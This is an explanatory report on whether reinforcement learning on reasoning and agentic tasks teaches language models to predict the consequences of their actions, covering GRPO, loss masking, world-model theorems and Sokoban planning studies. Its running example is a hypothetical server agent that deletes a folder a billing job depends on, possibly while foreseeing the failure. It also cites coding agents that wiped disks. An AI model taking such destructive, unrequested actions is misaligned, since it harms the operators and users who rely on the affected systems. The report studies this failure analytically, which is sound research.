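# Does reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks teach language models to foresee the consequences of their actions?

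## What foresight means and how reasoning models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly use these models as agents, which means the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. An agent has foresight when it predicts how an action would change its environment and uses that prediction to choose what to do. Developers also train many of these models by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to reason at length before they answer or act. This training does not necessarily improve their foresight.

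Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent lists the folders by size, finds a 40-gigabyte folder that no person has opened in months, and is about to delete it. But a billing program reads its templates from that folder at two o'clock every morning.

The immediate result is easy to predict. The folder disappears, the disk has 40 gigabytes more room, and the terminal prints nothing. A transition is one such step in an environment, consisting of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. Next-state prediction means predicting what the agent will observe after a given action in a given state. An agent can predict this transition perfectly without noticing anything wrong.

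The trouble comes several transitions later, when the billing program starts, looks for its templates and stops with an error, so the invoices do not go out. To foresee this, the agent has to chain its predictions, feeding each one into the next, and errors compound. If each prediction is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten comes out right about 60% of the time and a chain of twenty about 36%. Real errors are not this independent, but the problem is familiar to people who build these systems. *Internalizing the Future* (2026), a paper on planning in language-model agents, gives severe compounding errors as a reason not to simulate the future in fine detail, token by token.

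The agent also has to use its predictions when it chooses. It might be able to describe the whole chain of consequences if asked, yet delete the folder anyway because it didn't consider them when deciding. With lookahead, the agent would simulate the results of deleting the folder, moving it to another disk and asking the administrator, and compare them before acting. Without lookahead, an agent is prone to myopic choice, which means picking the action that looks best now, such as deleting the biggest folder on the list, although its later results are worse.

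Predicting one step, chaining predictions over many steps, and using predictions to choose an action require different tests. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict how text environments respond, sorts existing tests partly along these lines: accuracy on a single step, consistency over many steps, and usefulness to the agent that consults the predictions.

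An agent can foresee harm without caring about it. For example, it may predict that deleting a folder will make the billing run fail and delete it anyway, because its instructions mentioned disk space but not invoices, or because its training rewarded only finishing the task. The invoices are lost just as they would be if the agent had not foreseen the failure. A destructive action is therefore weak evidence of poor prediction unless someone has separately checked what the agent expected. Better prediction would also not make an indifferent agent care about the harm.

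### States, policies and world models

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary, which comes from control theory and reinforcement learning. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which on the server means every file, running program and scheduled job. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Usually the agent sees only an observation $o_t$, perhaps a few lines of terminal output, instead of the state, so it has to work from its history $h_t$, the record of its observations and actions so far. Some failures of foresight are gaps in that record. If the billing schedule is in a file the agent has never opened, the agent needs to look for it, because it can't learn the schedule by thinking harder about the folder.

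A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Given a task $g$ and history $h_t$, it assigns a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ to each possible action $a_t$. For the agents discussed here, the policy is the language model. A world model predicts what the agent will observe next, given the history and a candidate action. It can be a separate system or an ability of the network that chooses the actions.

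Some writers use the term "world model" far more loosely. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that every language model is formally a special case of a world model, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the appending of that token as the transition. The construction works, but it does not help with the folder example, because the result of appending a token is trivial to predict. The hard part is predicting the environment's response, which the agent does not write.

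Reinforcement learning can be done with or without a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Model-based methods use a world model, either learned or supplied, to simulate the results of possible actions, either to choose the next action or to train the policy. In model-free methods, the learner tries actions and uses the resulting rewards to update either its policy directly or its estimates of future reward.

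A model-free learner can still end up behaving prudently. If it loses reward whenever it deletes a folder that a program is using, it will come to delete fewer such folders. It may have learned how deletion affects other programs, or only that the delete command tends to lose reward. In familiar cases, its behavior would look the same either way. But a learner that merely avoids deleting will still use an unfamiliar command that has the same effect, such as one that renames the folder.

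### What a model has before the rewards start

The usual training of reasoning models is model-free in this sense, but it starts from a network that has already learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Although this pretraining objective was not designed to teach how environments behave, the text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, including accounts from people who deleted the wrong folder.

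Zhu makes the connection exact. Write an interaction as a sequence of task, observation, action, observation, action and so on. The probability of the next action and the observation after it then splits into two factors:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

The left-hand factor is a policy and the right-hand one is a world model. A network that learns to continue such sequences practices both through the same training method, so a model may already have a fair ability to predict the next state before reinforcement learning begins. However, Zhu warns that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. A reasoning model's good predictions therefore do not show, on their own, that reinforcement learning produced them, which is why the same model has to be compared before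 and after reinforcement learning.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained it by prompting models with worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. An agent could also use it to write down a prediction before acting, such as "if I delete this, some other program may fail".

In outcome-reward RL, developers reward only success, meaning a correct final answer or a completed task, and no longer specify what the text a model writes before its answer should look like. In this report, a reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how a Chinese developer used this process. The company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it to imitate human solutions.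 A rule compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and test cases checked the programs. The scheme was not quite outcome-only, because the model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Some of the improvement came abruptly at step 8,200 of 10,400, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Even so, comparing one model before and after training isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning reasonably well.

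The better-known DeepSeek-R1's training added example conversations, rounds of supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen texts) and rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and keeping to one language. A difference between R1 and another model could therefore come from any of these. Neither model's score on AIME is much evidence about foresight, since a mathematics problem does not change in response to what the solver writes.

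### How GRPO works

Both models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The current model first writes several answers to the same question, which differ because it samples its tokens at random. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 16. A checker then scores each answer. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives, an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

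Next the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group.

Take a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. Each of these squared is 0.25, so the average square is 0.25 and its root, the standard deviation, is 0.5. Dividing by that gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. (This takes the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the size of the group. Software that divides by one less than the size gets ±0.87, and nothing of interest changes.)

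The update then makes every token of the first and fourth answers more probable in the context where it occurred, and every token of the second and third less probable. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so the update reinforces a blunder halfway through a correct solution and discourages the good opening of a solution that went wrong only in its last line. The hope is that these errors average out over many samples, since blunders occur more often in failures than in successes. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate model scores each step of the reasoning, but outcome-reward RL does not use it.

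Two methods limit how much a single update changes the model. The first compares a token's new probability with its old one and stops pushing it further once the ratio leaves a set range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, training stops pushing the probability of a token that started at 0.30 up once it exceeds 0.36, or down once it falls below 0.24. The second method adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

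Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO is based, trains a second network alongside the policy, typically of comparable size, to estimate how much reward a partly written answer will earn. GRPO needs less memory and computation, mainly because it replaces this network with the group's average reward. PPO's second network does make a kind of prediction, but only of the eventual reward, not of the next state.

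How much a model learns from a group of answers depends heavily on how many of them succeed. If all succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps only samples with a nonzero advantage for its updates. If one answer in sixteen succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.87, while each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers hardly vary, and mentions a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation. The drawback is that rare successes on hard questions, which may be just what a model should learn from, would then count for less. The lone success would count for a little under twice as much as a success in an evenly split group, instead of almost four times as much.

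The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets the same total penalty as a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and each of its tokens gets a hundredth as much. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries now average over all the tokens in the group together, so within a group, each token in a long wrong answer gets the same penalty as each token in a short one. "Trained with GRPO" can therefore refer to somewhat different procedures.

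### From one answer to many turns

Agentic RL applies the same training method to a model that acts in an environment and observes the results. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The agent receives an observation and some recent history, writes a thought, and issues an action, and then the environment returns the next observation. When the episode ends, a single reward records whether the task succeeded. The paper's main test bed is ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent has to find and use objects to complete household tasks.

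The advantages are calculated the same way for an agent. If it attempts the same household task four times and succeeds only on the first and last attempts, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1, +1, but each number now covers a whole episode. If a successful attempt took thirty turns, opening a drawer needlessly at turn four gets the same +1 as the action that completed the task. The calculation also doesn't compare what the agent expected with what the environment returned. The accuracy of a thought such as "the drawer will be empty" affects the reward only insofar as it helps the agent finish. Developers who want to reward accurate predictions directly have to add world-model training, which Xu and colleagues run as a separate stage before the training for task success.

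The reward can also come too early. If the episode ends once the server's disk has enough room, the model receives its reward hours before the billing program fails.

### LeCun's claim and his exemption

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research and now chair of the start-up AMI Labs, thinks that agents need to predict the results of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in a talk on 1 April that almost none of the current agentic systems are "capable of predicting the outcome" of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He defined a world model much as above, as something that takes the current state and an imagined action, predicts the resulting state, and can then be used for planning. His criticism therefore applies to predicting the result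 of even a single action, not only a long sequence of them.

LeCun put it more strongly in Annelies Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, where he called language models "completely incapable" of predicting consequences. He exempted coding and mathematics, arguing that reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. LeCun has a commercial stake in this, since AMI Labs, which Gamble describes as a portfolio company of Zetta, builds world models of the kind he recommends. His stake doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

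LeCun's exemption could be very wide, since files, commands and error messages are all symbols. His reason for it seems to cover the agent on the server and much of what other language-model agents do. But he may mean to exempt only writing programs, not acting through them. The Chinese-language news site 鉅亨網, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, reports that he cited coding agents that wiped disks by mistake, even though he considers the models most dependable in coding, where people can at least check the code afterwards.

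LeCun's underlying argument, in the same report, is that a language model can state what might happen if it did something, but does so by reproducing patterns from its training text, without simulating anything. On this view, a chain of thought finds the plan that sounds best. This claim about mechanism is hard to test from the outside, but researchers can test whether the stated consequences are correct in situations the training text did not cover, and whether the agent's choices change when the consequences change.

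Others hold that a competent agent must already contain such predictions, whatever its designers intended. Zhu writes that to make effective decisions, a policy must often implicitly capture the dynamics of its environment, and a theorem proves a version of this for sufficiently general agents. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered, Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown argued more broadly that a simple objective like next-token prediction can produce complex abilities, and pointed to internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed.

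LeCun could still be partly right, given the qualifiers "often" and "implicitly". A policy may have learned that deleting folders in use goes badly and still be unable to predict what the billing program will do at two in the morning.

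## Why rewarding correct outcomes might or might not teach prediction

Pretraining gives a model practice at predicting both actions and the environment's replies. Agentic RL usually trains the model only on the tokens it writes, so it still reads the environment's replies but no longer practices predicting them.

### Which tokens the training signal reaches

Suppose the agent on the server finishes its job in three turns. The token counts here are invented.

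| Part | Content | Tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $o_0$ | The task, which is to free up disk space | 60 | 0 |
| $a_0$ | A thought, and a command that lists folders by size | 40 | 1 |
| $o_1$ | The list of folders | 300 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | A thought that nothing uses the largest folder, and a command that deletes it and shows the free space | 50 | 1 |
| $o_2$ | A disk report with 40 gigabytes more free space | 200 | 0 |
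| $a_2$ | A closing message that the job is done | 30 | 1 |

Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be all the tokens of the episode in order, $\theta$ the network's weights and $A$ the advantage. Leaving out GRPO's limits on the size of an update, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -A \sum_{k=1}^{N} m_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k})$$

The mask $m_k$ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for any other. *Selective Rollout* (2026) gives the same loss as a sum over the positions of action tokens. In the example, 120 of the 680 tokens count. Turn by turn, the loss is

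$$-A\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a_0 \mid h_0) + \underbrace{0\cdot\log\pi_\theta(o_1 \mid h_0,a_0)}_{\text{masked}} + \log\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid h_1) + \underbrace{0\cdot\log\pi_\theta(o_2 \mid h_1,a_1)}_{\text{masked}} + \log\pi_\theta(a_2 \mid h_2)\Big]$$

The masked terms are the world-model factor from Zhu's equation, so only the policy factor is left.

The mask follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's replies, so its logarithm is a sum. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the environment's replies come from a distribution that does not depend on the model's weights, $\theta$. Changing the weights can change which command the model issues, but not how the server responds to a given command. The environment's terms therefore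 disappear when the sum is differentiated with respect to $\theta$.

There are also practical reasons for the mask. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, warns that an unmasked loss would reward memorizing the contents of particular databases. *Selective Rollout* reports large spikes in the gradient when the environment returns unexpected text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's manual, describes forgetting the mask as the mistake that spoils everything else without an obvious sign, and recommends that the code stop with an error if the mask looks wrong.

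Leaving out the mask would not teach good prediction. The advantage multiplies every term, so after a failed episode the update would make the server's actual replies *less* probable. A loss that teaches prediction must exclude the advantage. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present such a loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, alongside the usual loss on actions, and note that standard agentic RL uses only the latter. Adding the prediction loss is a form of world-model training.

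The replies still affect what the model learns. They stay in its context, so it can learn which command to use after a certain error message. The same weights produce actions and predictions, so every update to the actions also shifts the predictions a little. Nothing in the loss controls the direction of that shift, so the predictions could get better or worse.

The mask also includes any prediction that the model writes in its thoughts. In the example, the thought that nothing uses the folder is false, but the disk has room when the episode ends. If other attempts at the task failed, this one therefore gets a positive advantage, and training makes every token of the false thought more probable. In another attempt, the model might think that a scheduled job could need the folder and search for such jobs. That attempt would earn the same reward if it finished, and less if the search used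 up its turns.

### What a competent agent must know

A reward for actions could still force an agent to learn what its actions do, if there were no other way to earn the reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. The result depends on assumptions about the agent's environment and competence, but not on how the agent was trained or built.

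The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules must not change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

The agent's competence is measured by how often it achieves goals, compared with the best possible agent. A simple goal is to bring about one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of $n$ simple goals has depth $n$. An agent can also receive an either-or goal, which it meets by completing any one of several sequences. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

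The theorem is that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can work out the environment's transition probabilities. Write $P$ for the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P$ for the estimate. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose, for example, that a restart command fails 30% of the time. An observer gives the agent an either-or goal of running the command ten times from the same state and having it fail either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Each option requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing. The chance of at most two failures in ten is about 38%, so with $r=2$ a good agent pursues more than two failures. The chance of at most three is about 65%, so with $r=3$ it pursues at most three. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3. The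 observer never looks inside the agent or asks it to predict anything. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

With $P=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.19 of the truth at depth 11 and within 0.06 at depth 101. The agent's success rate matters less than depth. At depth 101, an agent that does only half as well as possible still gives an estimate within 0.08.

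The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes a disaster 1% of the time, the error at depth 101 with $\delta=0.1$ can be almost 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability of the disaster. An agent could therefore be as competent as the theorem requires and still choose as if the disaster never happened. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents with limited horizons need not learn low-probability transitions.

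The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. To reach a certain state at the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to get there. It would choose the same action whether its two options had a 90% and a 20% chance of success or a 30% and a 20% chance. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on all such goals put no useful limit on any single transition probability. A one-step agent may have a world model, but it doesn't need one to choose the best action.

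They also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behavior and, at every depth, failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents managed longer goals on average, with the error falling roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This suggests that the result does not require the agent to be competent at every goal, though the environment was very small.

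Language models normally choose at random among likely tokens, and they rarely see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between the two options always does at least half as well as possible, yet nothing can be learned from its choices.

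The extension to hidden states requires goals about the true state of the world. But Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal at goals about its *observations* without knowing the underlying world. Getting a disk report to show more free space is a goal about observations. Some developers check the environment itself when the episode ends, as in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026). If that check included the templates, the billing program would matter to the agent's reward.

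### Does the theorem apply to training on mathematics?

It would be easy to read the theorem as a proof that reasoning models must have world models.

 DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics training fits its assumptions badly, whichever way one describes that training.

If each token is an action, as in *From Tokens to States*, the theorem doesn't apply. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, and the model cannot return from a longer text to a shorter one. Even if the theorem did apply, it would only guarantee a perfect model of something trivial. The only transition is appending a token, so $P$ is always 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero.

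If the whole answer counts as one action, the grade follows immediately. The goal then has only one step, and the theorem does not cover one-step goals.

Mathematics training might still improve foresight through transfer. A model that learns to anticipate whether a substitution will simplify an equation may get better at anticipating other things. But the theorem gives no reason to expect this, since it links competence in an environment only to knowledge of that environment.

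Agentic RL fits the theorem more closely. In ALFWorld, the agent gets replies, pursues goals that take many steps, and can close a drawer it has opened. But it trains on only a few kinds of household task, far fewer goals than the theorem covers. The server fits less well than ALFWorld because an agent that deletes a folder with no backup cannot return to the earlier state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions, where foresight matters most.

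Even where the theorem applies, it establishes what knowledge a trained agent must contain, but not where that knowledge came from. A competent agent may have learned during pretraining how servers behave. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have proved only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### When reward makes thinking worthwhile

Outcome-reward RL can make models write longer chains of thought, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If predictions are useful thoughts, reward may reinforce them too. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, work out when reward reinforces thinking of any kind.

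Their *thought MDP* extends a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An MDP also includes a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. The thought MDP adds a thought state $\tau$, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how each thought action changes the thought state. At each step the agent either acts or thinks. Thinking earns no reward and does not change the environment, but the agent's next choice can depend on its thought state. For a language model, the thought actions are the tokens that do not count toward the final answer.

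An optimal agent in this model never thinks. Thinking for $k$ steps before acting would multiply the value of its eventual rewards by $\gamma^k$, so it does better to take the same action at once. Thinking helps only an agent that doesn't yet act well without it.

Let $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ be the reward the agent can expect from environment state $s$ and thought state $\tau$, and $q_\pi(s,\tau,a)$ the reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$. An improvement step makes the agent switch from acting to a thought that leads to $\tau'$ only if

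$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > q_\pi(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best immediate action is worth 0.5. If the agent's behavior after a thought is worth 0.7, thinking is worth 0.63 and the agent learns to think. If that behavior is worth only 0.55, thinking is worth 0.495 and the agent acts immediately. The thought has to trigger better behavior that the agent *already has*, which is why Hanna and Corrado emphasize the state of the policy before reinforcement learning starts.

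Their simplest example is a corridor of ten squares. At first, the agent walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the second state and then walk. After four rounds it no longer thinks on the squares near the goal, and after ten it does not think at all.

They also used sums of five four-digit numbers to check whether language models meet the condition. Adding the running totals to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from about 5% to 96%, and all eleven models improved. But the researchers supplied the totals, which left the models with a much easier final step. The test shows that good thoughts help these models, but not that the models would produce them. It also involved no reinforcement learning.

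A second experiment did train an agent, a small network moving in a grid of 25 squares. The network first learned by imitation to walk to one corner after the symbol A and to the opposite corner after the symbol B. Hanna and Corrado then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. It learned much faster when it could output the symbols as thoughts than when it could not, and networks with no prior training learned nothing. A trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second.

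The symbol A works as a switch, and the agent doesn't need to predict what will happen when it walks. Hanna and Corrado state that their model of thinking involves no forward prediction or search. So reward can produce a lot of useful thinking without producing foresight, and a longer chain of thought is not by itself evidence of foresight.

For reward to favor written predictions under their condition, the starting model must sometimes write them, they must lead it to better actions, and those actions must earn more reward. In mathematics, the model has no environment whose responses it could predict. On the server, predicting that the billing run will fail helps only if the reward depends on the billing run. GRPO as described above has no discount, so longer thinking reduces the reward little until the model reaches the length limit, but the lack of a discount doesn't increase the reward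 for useless predictions.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

A network much smaller than a language model provides direct evidence that reward alone can produce internal predictions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from scratch over 250 million transitions, without being given a world model or trained to predict the next state. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

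The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal memory from one step to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict two things from the numbers at a single square. One was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever did. The other was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's memory did far better than similar probes on the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict these moves.

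Together, the probes' outputs for all the squares form a plan, with routes that join boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When the player had to stand still for five steps before moving, the plans became more accurate.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans in the network's memory. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They altered its memory to mark the short route as one the player would never take, and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

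| Layer altered | Player's route changed | Random change of similar size | Box's route changed | Random change of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these representations when it chooses. The theorem of Richens and colleagues cannot establish this for any agent. The results for boxes in the first layer are weaker, but the random changes also varied a lot between trials.

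The probes mostly detect the player's own future behavior, though, and a plan is not quite a model of what actions do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) come closer to finding such a model in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which examines the weights of a similar network. They found weights that extend a plan to the square where a planned move would lead, and others that stop a plan at a wall, and they describe both as parts of a learned transition model. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold plans cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The main features also appeared in four more networks that they trained separately.

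These networks started from random weights, so reinforcement learning must have produced the plans. This would be less certain with a language model, because reinforcement learning might only change how often the model uses what it learned in pretraining.

Sokoban is also unusually favorable to planning. The network receives the whole board as input, the rules never change, and a push affects only neighboring squares, which suits a memory laid out like the board. Most importantly, the reward depends on foresight, because a player who ignores the later results of a push gets stuck. An agent working on a server can't observe most of it, and the agent's reward may never reflect the later results of its actions. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied also had an output that predicted future reward, which GRPO does not use.

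Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, so the finding is not limited to one design. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What an experiment could check

The masked loss suggests comparing the same model before and after training. Researchers could give both versions the same histories and actions and score how well they predict the replies. Training on mathematics alone should produce no reliable gain, while any gain from agentic RL should be largest for the transitions that affect reward. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the server task, rewarding one as soon as the disk has room and the other only after the billing program has run. If outcome reward teaches prediction, only the second copy should become better at predicting the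 billing failure.

One could test whether longer goals require better world models by training copies of a model in the same environment on goals of different depths. Each copy's either-or choices would then reveal the transition probabilities implicit in its policy. Copies that became competent at deep goals should yield accurate estimates for common transitions, but not necessarily for rare ones. The test could also ask each copy to state the probabilities, because a model might choose as though a command fails 30% of the time but give a different figure when asked. Its stated predictions would then understate what it has learned.

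Researchers could use the thought MDP to forecast, before any reinforcement learning, whether training will make predictions more common. They could insert accurate predictions into the starting model's thoughts and measure whether it completes more tasks than it does with irrelevant text of the same length. If the predictions don't help, there is no reason to expect reward to make them more common. If they help, and the model sometimes writes them unprompted, they should become more common during training.

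The Sokoban method could also work on language models. Researchers could use probes, both before and after training, to look for a later event, such as the billing failure, in the model's internal activity as it chooses a command. If a probe detects the event, they could alter that activity and see whether the agent still deletes the folder.

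## Next-state prediction before and after reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after agentic RL in ALFWorld. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained several versions of it, called checkpoints. One learned only to predict the next observation, another only to complete tasks, and a third to predict first and then to complete tasks. Because they all started from the same model, differences in their predictions come from the training.

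In task training, the model attempted each household task eight times, with at most 15 turns per attempt. GRPO updated the model 300 times based on whether each attempt ended in success. Prediction training rewarded the model for predicting observations close in meaning to the real ones.

### How the prediction test worked

The researchers tested the checkpoints on 512 transitions held out from the prediction training. Each prompt contained the task, the latest observations and actions, and a candidate action. In one example of the format, the agent stands at a shelf and the candidate action is to go to desk 1. The game's actual response is that the agent arrives at the desk and sees a credit card and a keychain.

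Xu and colleagues did not grade written answers. They looked at the probabilities each checkpoint gave along the real reply, token by token, and reported what they call per-token entropy, where lower is better. The usual score is the prediction loss of Lu and colleagues, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the reply:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_t, a_t, y_{<k})$$

A true token adds 0.11 to this sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the sum sharply.

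Entropy in the strict sense measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities, regardless of the true token. A model that is 90% sure of the wrong word has the same low entropy as one that is 90% sure of the right word. Xu and colleagues write that they scored the checkpoints against the true tokens, which suggests they used the formula above. If they computed strict entropy instead, their result measures confidence, and accuracy only indirectly.

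No model could score zero, because an agent that has never visited the desk can't know that there is a keychain on it. The average combines such unpredictable details with stock phrases, such as those announcing that the agent has arrived.

### Better at the tasks, worse at predicting

The table gives success rates on tasks similar to those in training and on unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues plot the entropy results as bars without printing the values, so the last column gives only the direction.

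| Training | Success on similar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Entropy compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 15.6% | – |
| Prediction only | 33.6% | 31.8% | Lower (better) |
| Task reward only | 84.6% | 71.9% | Higher (worse) |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.0% | 81.8% | Lower, with most of the improvement kept |

In this setting, training on task reward alone made the model more than four times as successful at the task but worse at predicting the next state. This is the most direct evidence available on whether outcome-reward RL teaches next-state prediction.

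The result doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, which concerns an agent's choices and not its stated predictions. After task training, a model might reliably open a closed drawer before reaching into it, yet give a lower probability than it did before to the sentence the game prints when the drawer opens.

The average could also hide an improvement, because the task-trained agent may have become better at predicting the steps on its usual route and worse at predicting everything else. It visited 8.1 distinct states per attempt, compared with 14.8 for the starting model, and finished in 12.6 turns instead of 28.0. The transitions for the prediction training came from the starting model's exploration. If the test transitions did too, many of them show states the task-trained agent no longer reaches.

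A bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues prompted the models to write the observation immediately, without thinking first. They did this to compare the checkpoints fairly, but task training had taught the model to write a thought before each action. A model that has become worse at immediate predictions might still predict well after a few sentences of reasoning.

The format of the request may also affect the results. During its 300 updates, the task-trained model always answered with a thought and an action, so it may give a low probability to the opening words of an observation just because it has learned to answer in a different format. The prediction-trained model had an advantage because it had practiced on almost the same request. To distinguish lost knowledge from an unfamiliar format, researchers could let every checkpoint think first and then grade the observation it writes.

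The experiment was also small. The reported error ranges come from repeated attempts by the same checkpoints, which suggests that the researchers trained each checkpoint only once. They repeated part of the study with another model, Qwen3-8B, on $\tau^2$-Bench, a simulated customer-service job in which the agent talks to a user and calls software tools. There they measured success rates and changes in the weights, but did not repeat the prediction test. Training on task reward alone also improved success much less than in the main experiment, from 33.7% to 39.3%.

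### What the two kinds of training change in the weights

Xu and colleagues also compared the checkpoints' weights. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adds an update $\Delta$ to each matrix, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this update into simple parts:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

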